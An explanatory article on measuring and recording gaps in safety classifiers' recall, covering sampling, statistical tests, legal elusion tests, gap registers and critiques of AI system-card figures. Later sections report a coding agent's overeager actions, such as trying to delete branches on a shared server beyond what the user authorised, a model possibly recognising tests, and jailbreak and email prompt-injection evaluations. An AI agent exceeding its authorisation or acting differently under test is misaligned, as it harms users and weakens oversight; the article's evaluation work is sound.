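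Weighting missed posts by views changes what the size of a gap means. If one missed post reaches a million people and 99 others reach ten each, a count of posts treats all 100 equally, while the popular post accounts for almost all of a measure based on views. Weighting by views makes sense for a public feed but is less useful for private messages, where an abuser may need to reach only one child.

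### What user reports add

Users sometimes report harmful messages that the classifier missed. Each confirmed report adds a known miss, so reports put an upper limit on recall. If users report 12 of the 100 misses in the example, the team knows that recall is at most 900 out of 912, or 98.7%, but not how far below that it is.

People who trade abuse images in coded slang have no reason to report each other. Dobi and colleagues note that users often do not report content they went looking for, that many other harms go under-reported, and that rare harms produce too few reports for reliable statistics. Across Pinterest's policies, prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed reports. Wei and colleagues mention the opposite problem, that some users report harmless posts out of malice.

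A fall in reports is weak evidence that a gap has closed. Reports are more useful for finding new kinds of misses, such as those caused by a slang term no reviewer had heard of. The team can then search for these misses in a proper sample.

### Discarded documents in lawsuits

Lawyers have dealt with the same problem for years. In a large American lawsuit, each side must hand over the documents relevant to the other side's requests. Software or human reviewers discard most of the collection, and the opposing side wants to know what was discarded. The law firm Sidley describes this "null set" as the documents that no search term matched plus those that reviewers judged irrelevant. In an elusion test, one side reviews a random sample of the null set. Hunton, another law firm, explains that the elusion rate is the share of relevant documents in that sample.

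A low elusion rate doesn't guarantee high recall. In a dispute between Deal Genius and O2COOL, Deal Genius sampled 2,397 documents from its null set and found two relevant ones, a rate of 0.08%, according to a decision on FindLaw. The decision also gives a figure of 590,706 documents, and at that rate a null set of about that size would contain nearly 500 relevant ones. Deal Genius's recall would then be about 50% if it had already found 500 relevant documents, and about 99% if it had found 50,000.

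Some courts therefore require an estimate of recall as well. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, in *In re Peanut Farmers Antitrust Litigation* (2020), ordered the parties to sample both piles, the documents they had found and those they had discarded. With messages in place of documents, its formula is:

Harmful messages caught ≈ flagged messages × (harmful ones in the flagged sample ÷ size of that sample)

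Misses ≈ unflagged messages × (harmful ones in the unflagged sample ÷ size of that sample)

Recall ≈ harmful messages caught ÷ (harmful messages caught + misses)

The order calls for 300 documents from the found pile and at most 2,500 from the discards. In the running example, 300 flagged messages would contain about 27 harmful ones, which gives the correct figure of 900 caught. But a sample of 2,500 unflagged messages has a 78% chance of containing no misses. If it contains one, that miss counts as 396, and estimated recall drops to 69%. With samples of this size, the team would therefore estimate recall at either about 100% or no more than 69%, and both are wrong. The formula works for content moderation, but these sample sizes do not, because harmful messages are usually much rarer than relevant documents.

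Companies could also borrow the courts' rules for reviewers. Under the Virginia order, an expert reviews a single mixed sample without knowing which pile each document came from. ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, warns that knowing every document was once judged irrelevant may bias reviewers and distort such tests. Someone who checks only unflagged messages, nearly all of them harmless, could easily develop the same bias. Mixing in some flagged messages helps prevent this.

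The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), earlier ordered a similar test with a third group, for documents that a person had read and rejected. A company whose reviewers check the messages its classifier flags needs this group too, because reviewers will sometimes clear a harmful message. These mistakes lower the recall of the whole system, but retraining the classifier will not fix them.

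Both orders suggest that recall of 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate search, but both warn that recall alone is not decisive. The parties also have to consider whether the missed documents are new and important or just duplicates. A safety team should likewise read the items its classifier missed, because missing sixty copies of one spam message lowers recall as much as missing sixty different threats.

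### What the test cases do to the figure

Production sampling is expensive, so many recall figures come from test sets, where recall can depend as much on the mix of cases as on the classifier. In the running example, the released version catches 60% of harmful messages in slang and 95.3% of the others. Slang makes up 15% of the harmful messages in the test, so overall recall is 90%. If slang made up half, the same classifier would have a recall of about 78%.

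The two recall figures in OpenAI's July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent, 0.960 for the fast topical classifier and 0.838 for the reasoning monitor, come from very different tests. OpenAI tested the topical classifier on prompts and answers that resembled production traffic, using synthetic labels instead of labels from human reviewers. The 0.960 figure mostly reflects the minimum recall OpenAI set when it chose the threshold.

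The monitor's much harder set combined cases that an earlier version had missed with cases on the border between high-risk and low-risk research. Biology experts labelled all of these by hand and checked their judgements against each other's.

It is tempting to multiply the two figures and conclude that the pair catches 80% of dangerous material. That would be valid only if OpenAI had measured both on the same dangerous messages:

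Recall of the pair = share of dangerous messages that the topical classifier passes on × share of those that the monitor catches

The 0.960 figure covers all biology, including many homework questions. Dangerous messages may be easier to recognise as biology than the average biology question, or harder if the user has disguised them. The 0.838 figure covers cases that OpenAI picked because they were difficult, so the monitor would probably do better on ordinary dangerous requests. OpenAI also runs both checks at several points in each turn of a conversation, including on the user's message, calls to external tools and the final answer, so a later check may catch a request that an earlier one missed. The pair's true recall could be well above or below 80%. To measure it, OpenAI would have to run the whole sequence on one set of dangerous conversations with one set of labels.

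### Tests built from old misses

Teams tend to collect the misses they find and test the next version on them. This works well for checking repairs, but it is a bad way to compare versions. Here is the running example with three different test sets.

| Harmful messages in the test | Recall, released version | Recall, candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 90% | 90.5% |
| Only the 100 that the released version missed | 0% | 25% |
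| Only the 900 that the released version caught | 100% | 97.8% |

The released version scores zero on the old misses because the set contains only harmful messages it failed to catch, so the candidate cannot score lower. The candidate's 25 repairs look like a huge improvement on this set, but its recall over all harmful messages has risen by only half a point. The set cannot show the candidate's 20 new misses, because those are messages that the released version catches. A candidate that repaired the same 25 messages but missed 200 that the released version catches would also score 25%.

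The bias favors the released version instead if the team takes its test cases from harmful messages that this version flagged and reviewers confirmed. The released version then scores 100%, and any replacement can only look equal or worse.

A team can use both sets if it weights each by its share of all harmful messages. In the example, weighting 97.8% by 90% and 25% by 10% gives the correct total of 90.5%. But these weights are the released version's recall and miss rate, so the team still has to estimate them from unselected cases.

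OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an example of a test designed around earlier versions. OpenAI turned off its production safeguards and measured how often the language models, rather than classifiers, refused to help. The test is a fixed set of adversarial prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity, which other AI models wrote to get past OpenAI's models. Astra had high refusal rates, while GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol had lower ones. OpenAI says the lower scores were expected because the prompts were designed to jailbreak earlier models.

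Half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to produce Astra's training data, which helps show that Astra did not just learn one attacker's habits. The older models are still at a disadvantage, however, and prompts aimed at them may not include attacks that work only on Astra. OpenAI also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on its cyber jailbreak evaluations, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI chose those prompts in a similar way, that choice accounts for some of the difference.

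Another test in the card provides better evidence because the attacker adapts to each model's answers over several turns, so it has at least a chance of finding a weakness that only the new model has. Astra improved on earlier models in that test too.

### When the labels are wrong

Few companies can pay people to label 150,000 messages every time they want to measure recall. Pinterest uses a large language model to label its samples, which Dobi and colleagues say costs less than a tenth as much as human review. Wei and colleagues require human labels because a model's mistakes bias the estimate. When misses are rare, even a very low rate of labeling errors can make the estimate useless.

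Suppose a classifier catches 900 of 1,000 harmful messages, and the other 100 are among the 990,000 messages it leaves unflagged. A labelling model that recognises 90% of harmful messages and wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless ones as harmful would correctly identify 90 of the 100 misses and add about 990 false ones. The team would count about 1,080 misses instead of 100. Even with the 900 catches labelled correctly, the team would estimate recall at about 45% instead of 90%, and might spend months trying to close a gap that is mostly labelling error.

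Dobi and colleagues give a standard correction for this, the Rogan–Gladen formula:

True rate = (measured rate − f) ÷ (r − f)

Here f is the share of harmless messages that the labelling model wrongly marks as harmful, and r is its own recall. In the example, the measured rate is 0.109%, f is 0.1% and r is 90%, so the formula gives the true rate of about 0.01%, or 100 misses. But the formula works only if the team knows f almost exactly. If the team believed f was 0.11%, the formula would give a negative number of misses.

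For harm this rare, it is safer to have people check every message that the labelling model marks as harmful. In a sample of 150,000 unflagged messages, that would be about 160, a manageable number. Similarly, when Pinterest's figures jump, experts review the violations that most influence the estimate before anyone accepts the change as real. Checking the marked messages removes false misses but does not recover harmful messages that the labelling model overlooked. For those, people also need to label a random part of the sample, as Pinterest's reviewers do.

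Errors that the labeller shares with the classifier are more dangerous because they hide a gap. If the labeller doesn't understand the coded slang either, the 60 missed messages will be marked as harmless. The slice then appears to contain only 90 harmful messages, all of which the classifier caught, so measured recall rises from 60% to 100%. A larger sample won't reveal the error. The team needs a labeller who knows the slang, which for some kinds of harm may mean a specialist or someone from the community that uses it.

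Changing the labelling model can also look like a change in the classifier. Dobi and colleagues found that recall differed by at least ten points between individual models they tried as labellers, so they check each new labelling model against expert labels before relying on it.

### Disputed cases

Sometimes a label is debatable rather than wrong. ChatGPT agent's monitor must separate high-risk from low-risk biology, and OpenAI concedes that experts do not fully agree on where to draw the line. If policy writers and test labelers draw it differently, the classifier will appear to have a gap wherever they disagree.

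Much can depend on the rule for settling such disagreements. At least ten people judged each comment that Wei and colleagues used, and it counted as toxic if at least half of them said so. Under that rule, 5.9% of comments were toxic. A stricter rule would have lowered that figure and also changed the filter's recall, since comments that nearly everyone finds toxic are probably easier to catch than those people disagree about.

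Suppose reviewers of the slang slice cannot agree on whether 30 of the 60 misses break the policy, but agree that the 90 messages the classifier catches do. Recall is 60% if the disputed messages count as harmful and 75% if they do not. Either figure is defensible, so the team should report both, along with the number of disputed messages.

When a heavily viewed violation keeps turning up in Pinterest's daily samples, experts decide whether it is a new kind of threat, a labelling error or a case the policy does not clearly cover. Retraining the classifier makes sense only for a new threat. A labelling error calls for better instructions to the labeller, and an unclear policy has to go back to the people who wrote it.

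## When is a difference between two versions large enough to count?

In the running example, the candidate has 20 new misses and 25 repaired ones, and its recall in the self-harm slice is 14 points lower than the released version's. Both results come from 1,000 harmful messages that represent a much larger number. Another 1,000 would have given somewhat different counts, so the team needs to know which differences are probably real and which could be due to chance.

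### McNemar's test

A message that both versions catch, or both miss, gives no hint as to which version is better. McNemar's exact test therefore uses only the messages on which the versions disagree. If the two versions were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to be a repaired miss as a new one, like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the chance that a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as the real one:

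p = 2 × (number of ways to get k or fewer heads in n tosses) ÷ 2ⁿ

Here n is the number of disagreements and k is the smaller of the two counts. (If the counts are equal, p is 1.)

Across all harmful messages, the two versions disagree on 45, split 20 to 25. A coin tossed 45 times gives a split at least that uneven more than half the time, so p is about 0.55. Among the self-harm messages the split is 16 to 2, and p is 2 × 172 ÷ 262,144, or about 0.001. The self-harm loss is therefore statistically significant, since its p is well below the conventional threshold of 0.05.

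The overall split is close to even because a real loss and a real gain nearly cancel out. Outside the slang and self-harm slices, the candidate introduces 4 misses and fixes 23, for a p-value of about 0.0003.

If the two versions disagree on fewer than six messages in a slice, the test cannot give a significant result at the 0.05 level, however bad the update was. Five new misses and no repairs give a p-value of 0.063, and six new misses and no repairs give 0.031.

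Teams lose information if they compare only the totals, as though each version had seen different messages. If a candidate catches 880 of the 1,000 messages instead of 900, with 20 new misses and no repairs, McNemar's test gives a p-value of about two in a million. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing two separate samples, uses only the totals and gives about 0.17, so a team relying on it would call an obvious loss insignificant.

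### What a non-significant result leaves open

If an update causes new misses in 5% of self-harm messages and fixes existing misses in another 2%, recall falls by 3 points. A team that tests 100 such messages has only about a 10% chance of getting a significant result. The rest of the time, it would truthfully report that it found no significant drop, despite the real fall in recall.

A confidence interval is more informative, because it gives the range of changes that fit the data reasonably well. For two versions tested on the same N harmful messages, an approximate 95% interval for the change in recall is:

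(repaired − new) ÷ N ± 1.96 × √(repaired + new − (repaired − new)² ÷ N) ÷ N

| Harmful messages | New misses | Repaired misses | p | Change in recall | 95% interval, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About self-harm | 16 | 2 | 0.001 | −14 points | −22 to −6 |
| All others outside slang | 4 | 23 | 0.0003 | +2.5 points | +1.2 to +3.9 |
| Total | 20 | 25 | 0.55 | +0.5 points | −0.8 to +1.8 |

The p-value of 0.55 for the total means only that the team has not found a difference. The team can also use the interval to rule out, with reasonable confidence, a fall of more than 0.8 points.

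In a very large test, even a small difference can be statistically significant. With 100,000 harmful messages, 300 new misses and 200 earlier misses repaired give a p-value below 0.0001, but recall has fallen by only 0.1 percentage points. Although that loss is almost certainly real, the team may still decide that it is too small to hold up a release.

A team can be quite unsure how large a known gap is and still be fairly sure that an update barely changed it. An interval for a single version's recall describes only the size of the gap. In the slang slice, both versions catch 90 of 150 messages, so the usual approximation gives each a recall of 0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 150), or roughly 0.52 to 0.68. The two versions also gave the same verdict on all 150 messages, so the candidate is very unlikely to be 16 points worse, which is the full width of that range.

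### The rule of three

For the slang slice, the formula for the change gives 0 ± 0, but seeing no new misses in the sample doesn't prove that the candidate will never cause one. If the true rate of new misses is r, the chance of seeing none in n messages is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3 ÷ n. This gives the rule of three, which says that after n cases with no events, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence.

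If a test of 150 messages finds no new misses, the true rate of new misses could still be as high as about 2%. On a platform with 10,000 harmful slang messages a month, that would be up to about 200 new misses.

The same arithmetic applies to published results. In September 2026 OpenAI tested dots, always-on agents built on GPT-6 Astra, by giving them misleading hints, and reported a misalignment rate of 0.00% across 151 tasks. The true rate on tasks like these could still be about 2%, so the two decimal places imply more precision than the test had.

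The rule also assumes that the cases are independent. In another of OpenAI's tests of dots, each of 100 runs delivered 500 emails, 166 of them attacks, and none of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. Dividing 3 by 16,600 gives a limit of about 0.02%. But each run's emails all went to the same agent in the same simulated setting, so it is safer to count runs, which gives a limit of 3% for runs with a successful attack. Similarly, sixty near-copies of one slang message provide little more evidence than the message itself.

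### Deciding in advance how much loss is too much

Medical researchers often test a new drug that is cheaper or has fewer side effects than the standard one, so it can be worth using even if it works slightly less well. Before the trial, they set a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest loss of benefit they will accept. The new drug passes only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies on the acceptable side of that margin.

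A non-inferiority margin reverses the burden of proof. If a team blocks a release only when it finds a significant drop, a small test makes release easier. With the margin, the wide interval from a small test makes the candidate fail until the team has better evidence.

Suppose the company sets a margin of one point for total recall and for each slice. The candidate passes on total recall, where the interval excludes a loss of more than 0.8 points, and clearly fails on self-harm. It also doesn't pass on slang, even though no verdicts changed, because with 150 messages the team can only rule out a loss of more than about two points. To rule out a loss of more than one point, the team would need 300 slang messages with no new misses. Whether that is worth the effort depends on what people use the slang for.

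The person accountable for the harm should set the margin, with advice from someone who knows the statistics, because the engineers who trained the candidate have an interest in a generous one. The company should fix the margin before anyone sees the candidate's results, as clinical researchers do, because afterwards it is too easy to choose a number that the candidate meets.

A margin is easier to judge as a number of missed messages. If users send 5,000 messages a month about self-harm that the classifier should flag, a one-point margin means accepting up to 50 more misses a month. In drug trials, the margin also has to be smaller than the standard drug's advantage over no treatment, or a useless drug could pass. With a ten-point margin, the classifier could lose up to a sixth of its detections in the slang slice, where recall is 60%, and all of them in a slice where recall is 10%. Even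 with a sensible margin, small losses can add up over releases unless the team also compares each candidate with a fixed reference.

### How many cases a rare harm needs

The number of harmful cases needed to show that a candidate is within the margin is roughly:

N = 7.85 × d ÷ m²

Here d is the share of harmful cases on which the two versions disagree, and m is the margin. The factor 7.85 corresponds to a 95% interval and an 80% chance that a candidate exactly as good as the released version will pass.

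Suppose two versions disagree on 4.5% of messages in which an adult tries to arrange a meeting with a child, the same rate as in the whole test. With a margin of two points, the team needs 7.85 × 0.045 ÷ 0.0004, or about 880 such messages. A one-point margin would require four times as many. If one message in 100,000 is of this kind, the team would have to label about 88 million random messages to find 880.

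Most teams will have far fewer cases. With 40, even a result with no new misses would be consistent with a new-miss rate as high as about 7%. The team could gather cases from other platforms or write artificial ones, but the interval only accounts for sampling error, not for the possibility that artificial messages are easier to recognise than real ones. Alternatively, the company can keep the old version running for this kind of harm, or accept a wider margin and say so. If it does neither, the accurate entry for the slice is that nobody knows whether the candidate is worse.

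### Testing many slices

Safety teams usually test many slices, because an overall figure can hide a loss like the one in self-harm. Each additional test adds another chance of a false alarm. If a team tests 20 slices at the 0.05 level and nothing has really changed, the chance of at least one significant result is as high as 64%. The chance is somewhat lower with McNemar's exact test, because small counts rarely allow a p-value just under 0.05. About half of these false alarms would look like losses.

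The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 slices and a significance level of 0.05, a result counts only if p is below 0.0025. The 14-point fall in recall on self-harm has a p-value of 0.0013, so it is statistically significant. With 50 slices the limit would be 0.001, and the same fall would not be.

The correction makes losses hardest to detect in small slices. With 20 slices, a significant result requires at least ten disagreements in one slice, all in the same direction, instead of six without the correction. Recall on a slice of 100 messages could fall from 96% to 87%, with nine new misses and no repairs, and the drop would not be significant. Other corrections, such as those that limit the share of false alarms among flagged slices, are less strict but also make some real losses harder to detect.

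In safety testing, a false alarm usually means a few days of extra work, while an overlooked loss reaches users. It therefore makes sense to use a loose limit first, then repeat the test on fresh messages for any slice that looks worse. A false alarm will usually disappear the second time. The team can also name a few critical slices beforehand and leave them out of the correction.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, describes a fairly loose screen of this kind. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each write a new final answer, and compared how often the answers broke its rules. It used Fisher's test with a significance threshold of 0.1 and did not correct for the number of comparisons. Two changes were significant: sexual content violations rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers, and mental health violations fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI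 then judged separately that the increase did not materially change the model's overall risk. It could have made the test more sensitive by counting the conversations on which the two models differed.

If a candidate has to meet a non-inferiority margin in every slice, adding slices makes a good candidate more likely to fail without making it easier for a bad one to pass. A candidate that is just as good as the released version, with an 80% chance of passing in each of 20 independent slices, has only about a 1% chance of passing in all of them. To raise that to about 80%, the team would need a 99% chance in each slice, which takes more than twice as many cases. Only a company with very large test sets can therefore use strict margins in every slice, and others will probably have to reserve them for the worst harms.

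### "Not statistically significant" in the GPT-6 Astra card

OpenAI uses this phrase for several score drops in its GPT-6 Astra card. Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on hateful requests that combine text and an image. In an appendix that OpenAI added on September 22, 2026, the cheaper GPT-6 Sol did worse than its predecessor on extremism. The smallest model, GPT-6 Luna, did worse on sexual content involving minors and on self-harm among users under 18. These scores measure the language models' own answers, not a classifier's verdicts, but the statistical question is the same.

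OpenAI does not name the test or give the number of cases or a confidence interval for any of these claims. The scores fell, and according to OpenAI's test, chance could plausibly explain the falls. That does not show that the new models are as safe as the old ones in these categories, or that any loss is smaller than some stated size.

The scores in OpenAI's earlier cards allow a rough estimate of how large a drop could be without being statistically significant in two of these cases. All the extremism scores in the July card and in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for that model's August updates, are multiples of 1/53, to three decimal places. This suggests a test of 53 conversations, although OpenAI does not say so. In July GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.962, which would be 51 of 53. If OpenAI used the same conversations in September, GPT-6 Sol's score could have been lower by as many as seven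 conversations, or 13 percentage points, without the difference being significant at the 0.05 level in McNemar's test.

The image test for hate is probably much larger than the one for extremism. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.999 on it in July, and a score that rounds to 0.999 requires at least 667 answers if OpenAI scored each one as either safe or unsafe. If Astra took the same test and Sol's score had not changed, a non-significant fall could have been at most about one percentage point. OpenAI describes both falls in the same words, but the evidence is fairly reassuring for hate and weak for extremism.

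OpenAI writes in the August card that performance on the tests for users under 18 was broadly comparable with that of earlier models, and that it observed no statistically significant differences. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.808 on eating disorders, up from 0.635 for the model it replaced. OpenAI may have meant the statement about significance to cover only the other categories. If it covers eating disorders too, the test was too small to confirm a gain of 17 points, and would probably have been too small to confirm a loss of that size. OpenAI also calls Luna's fall on self-harm in the same set of tests insignificant, but that test may have been too small to confirm a real loss as well, though the number of self-harm cases may be different.

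OpenAI does report some losses as significant. In the August card, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.901 on simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 0.967 for the previous ChatGPT model. OpenAI released it anyway, partly because it had seen no increase in undesirable responses in online experiments. That reason has the same weakness as the claims in the Astra card, because OpenAI does not say how large an increase those experiments could have detected.

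The jailbreak results in the appendix are easier to interpret because OpenAI prints 95% intervals with them. On cyber prompts, GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8% (75.4 to 83.5) and GPT-6 Luna 87.5% (83.8 to 90.5). The interval widths suggest roughly 400 prompts per category. With that many, a reader who has only two models' scores can't rule out chance for differences of up to about five points. Astra's lead of more than 30 points over GPT-5.6 Sol on the same prompts is far too large to be chance.

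To conclude more from the other results, a reader would need the number of cases in each category and how many changed in each direction, which are enough to calculate the p-value and the interval. OpenAI would also have to state the largest loss it would accept, and preferably to have set it before testing. To rule out a fall of more than two points in the extremism category, it would need about 150 conversations even if no answer got worse, and about 880 if the models disagreed on 4.5% of them.

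Totals alone are sometimes enough to show that a difference is unlikely to be chance. OpenAI reran 50,319 coding tasks from its own staff and flagged serious misbehavior in 66 of them for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42 for GPT-6 Sol. It does not say how many tasks were flagged for both models. If none were, McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.03, and any overlap would lower it. A reader can therefore be fairly confident that the drop was not due to chance, though part of it could be because GPT-6 Sol more often showed signs of recognising a test.

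## What should the record of a known gap contain?

The team in the running example has measured the slang gap and found that the update probably changed little there. If nobody writes this down, whoever tests the next version will have to work it out again or trust a colleague's memory. The finding belongs in a gap register, a list of the classifier's known gaps and their status.

A useful entry lets someone new to the gap rerun the test, tell whether recall has changed, and check whether the reasons for tolerating the misses still apply.

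### An entry for the slang slice

Suppose teenagers use the slang to buy and sell vapes, the platform carries about 10,000 such messages a month, and the released version is the fourth one the company has deployed. The entry could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Slice | Messages in which users under 18 offer or look for vapes in coded slang. A restricted annex lists the 40 slang terms. |
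| Status | Accepted limitation |
| Recall | Version 4 (released): 90 of 150, or 60%, with a 95% interval of 52% to 68%. Version 5 (candidate): the same 90 messages. Without 30 disputed messages: 90 of 120, or 75%. |
| False alarms | 300 of 9,000 harmless test messages, for both versions |
| Test set and labels | 150 messages from a search of live traffic for the 40 terms in August 2026. Two reviewers who know the slang labelled them under the June 2026 policy. Slang outside the list is untested. |
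| First version known to have the gap | Version 3, which catches 88 of the 150. Versions 1 and 2 no longer run. |
| Severity | Low. A missed message may help a teenager buy a vape. About 4,000 misses a month (3,200 to 4,800). |
| Other protections | Moderators review accounts that users report. They had already acted against the senders of 9 of the 60 missed messages. |
| Accepted by | Lena Brandt, head of youth safety, on October 12, 2026 |
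| Reasons | The harm is limited. A threshold low enough for 80% recall would raise false alarms from 300 to 1,100. Training data for the slang should be ready in March 2027. |
| Expires | April 12, 2027 |
| Reopen if | People use the slang for other drugs or for sexual content; monthly volume doubles; moderators stop reviewing reported accounts; the policy changes; a later version misses more than three of the 90 messages caught now. |

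The self-harm slice has no entry, because the released version catches 96% of those messages. If the company released the candidate anyway, the team would need to open an entry naming version 5 as the first version with the gap and the update as its cause. Otherwise, the team would mistake the regression for an ordinary known gap at the next comparison.

### What each field is for

The record should define the slice narrowly enough that two people would sort the same message the same way. If the definition were only "slang", someone could later use it to excuse misses on new slang for trading abuse images, even though nobody had measured or accepted those misses.

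The record should report recall with the counts behind it and its confidence interval. If a later test on 150 new messages gives 54%, a reader who knows only the earlier 60% may conclude that the classifier has got worse, though chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The record should also include the false-alarm count, because a team can usually raise recall just by lowering the threshold, which tends to produce more false alarms.

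Naming the test set and the labelling rules discourages people from comparing figures from different tests. The entry should also point to a stored copy of the messages with each version's verdict on every message, since the total doesn't show which misses are old. The slang entry includes a caveat that the search could find only terms already on the list, so 60% may well be too high for slang as a whole.

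"First version known to have the gap" means the oldest version in which anyone has found it. Version 3 has the gap, so version 4 did not cause most of it, but the classifier may not always have had it. Model names that include a date make this field easier to fill in. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free moderation model that returns a separate flag and score for each category of harm. A company that uses the model can test each category and record any gap under that exact model name.

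The record should include severity so that the team doesn't rank gaps by the number of misses alone. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes one way to grade it, in which a model rated harmful actions by the company's coding agent from 0 to 10. A fully reversible change to a user's own workspace scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company scored 10. A second scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On a similar severity scale for messages, the vape slang would score near 0 however many messages used it, and a single message arranging to meet a child would score near 10.

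If the record lists human moderators under other protections, it should also include the share of the classifier's misses that they reach. In the slang entry, moderators reached 9 of 60 misses, or 15%, though the true share could be anywhere from 8% to 26%. At 15%, about 3,400 of the 4,000 monthly misses meet no other safeguard. The moderators' overall catch rate is not a substitute for this figure, because cases that get past one layer can be harder for the next, as with the two checks in OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0.

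The record should name the one person who accepted the gap, because "the safety team accepted this" doesn't tell a later reader whom to ask. Each reason for accepting it should be specific enough for that reader to check, which "low priority" is not. For the slang slice, the reader can look at what people now use the slang for, rerun the threshold test and find out whether the training data arrived in March. If no one has accepted the gap, the acceptance field should stay empty and the status should be "known gap".

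An acceptance can easily stay in place after the reasons for it no longer hold, so the expiry date makes someone renew it or let it lapse. The reopening events cover changes that can't wait until that date. If dealers start using the vape slang to sell fentanyl in November, the company should reopen the entry then rather than wait until April.

### Unresolved bugs in medical devices

Makers of medical devices have had to keep similar lists for years. The software in an insulin pump or a heart monitor often has known bugs when its maker applies to sell it in the United States. *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), asks the maker to list every known, unresolved anomaly. For each one, it asks the maker to describe the problem, explain how it was found and, where possible, what causes it, evaluate its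 effect on safety and effectiveness, and give a risk-based reason for not fixing it. The guidance is not binding, but a maker who leaves the list out can expect the FDA to ask for it.

If the log on an infusion pump is an hour off after the clocks change, a nurse who reads it may think the last dose was an hour earlier than it was and give the next one too soon. An engineer might call the bug cosmetic because the pump still delivers the right dose. But the FDA wants the evaluation to take account of how people operate the device, so the maker has to consider the nurse's possible mistake before it can justify leaving the bug in.

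A classifier team could copy the rule that each problem gets its own reason. The team then could not cover the slang gap and five others with a single sentence about minor remaining issues.

The FDA's list would need some additions, though. A description is enough to identify a software bug, because an engineer can usually reproduce it on demand. A recall gap is a rate, which can't be interpreted without the test set and the interval. The record of a gap also needs an expiry date, because the FDA's list describes the software at the time of the application, while people who get harmful messages past a classifier keep changing what they write. The FDA's separate cybersecurity guidance comes closer to this problem by asking makers to assess whether an unresolved anomaly affects security, since a bug that rarely hurts anyone by accident may be very useful to an attacker.

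An FDA reviewer sees a device maker's list and can object before the device goes on sale. Most safety classifiers have no such regulator, so a company would have to find its own reviewer, preferably outside the team that trained the model.

### Expected failures in software tests

Programmers often want to keep running a test they know will fail. In pytest, a widely used Python testing tool, they can mark the test as an expected failure and attach a reason. If the marked test fails, pytest reports it separately from other failures and does not fail the run. If it passes, pytest reports an unexpected pass, which by default does not fail the run either.

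That default can hide a regression. If a programmer marks a test because of a known bug and a colleague fixes the bug months later, the test starts passing but the mark stays. If the bug then comes back, pytest treats the failure as expected, and nobody notices that a working feature has broken. In strict mode, an unexpected pass fails the whole run, so someone has to remove the mark as soon as the bug is fixed. After that, the run will fail if the bug returns.

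A programmer can also specify which kind of error pytest should expect. If the test raises a different error, pytest reports an ordinary failure, so the mark doesn't hide the new problem.

The team in the running example could mark the 60 slang messages that the released version misses as expected failures and treat the other 90 as ordinary tests. The worse candidate described earlier, which catches only 75 slang messages, would then fail at least 15 ordinary tests. A colleague could no longer justify accepting it just by recalling that the classifier was always weak on slang. Marking the whole slice as an expected failure would not have helped, because everyone would then expect low recall on slang.

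In strict mode, if a later version catches 20 of the 60 missed messages, the test run stops with 20 unexpected passes. The team then updates the entry to 110 of 150, or 73%, and turns those 20 messages into ordinary tests. If the version after that misses them again, the misses count as a new regression.

This works less neatly for classifiers than for ordinary software:

- If a classifier's verdicts vary between runs, strict mode would stop the test at random, so the team has to decide beforehand how often a version must flag a message to pass.
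- A candidate can pass every marked test by flagging nearly everything, so someone has to check its false alarms before celebrating.
- If developers train on the 60 marked messages, the next version may catch all of them and still miss most other slang. The team should close the entry only after a test on messages that the developers have never seen.

### Anthropic's figures for auto mode

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one of the company's own classifiers in a form fairly close to a register entry. Claude Code is an agent that writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. It normally asks for approval before running a command, and users got into the habit of clicking "approve". In auto mode, a classifier decides for them. A fast first stage blocks anything suspicious, and a slower second stage, which reasons before it answers, reconsiders whatever the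 first blocked.

| Test cases | Number | What the figure counts | First stage alone | Both stages | 95% interval, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Misses | 6.6% | 17% | 9% to 30% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% | 4.4% to 7.3% |
| Real actions in employees' sessions | 10,000 | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% to 0.5% |

Anthropic doesn't report intervals, so those in the last column are calculated from its totals using Wilson's method, which is more reliable for small samples than the formula used for the slang slice. The 17% is 9 actions out of 52, so the true rate could be anywhere from about half to nearly twice that. The first stage's 6.6% is harder to interpret because 6.6% of 52 is 3.4 actions, which isn't a whole number. It may be an average over several runs, and a record that included the counts would show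 whether it is.

An action is overeager when the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches (parallel copies of a project's code), and it tried to delete branches on a shared server. Anthropic collected the 52 cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The test therefore leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may do better or worse on those. It also leaves out actions that never reach the classifier, such as edits to files inside the project, which users can review and undo later.

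In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It calls the 17% miss rate a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully. ("Regression" here means worse performance than a human reviewer's, because there was no earlier classifier.) Because a miss rate can be tolerable for one group of users and not for another, the reasons field should specify which group the acceptance covers.

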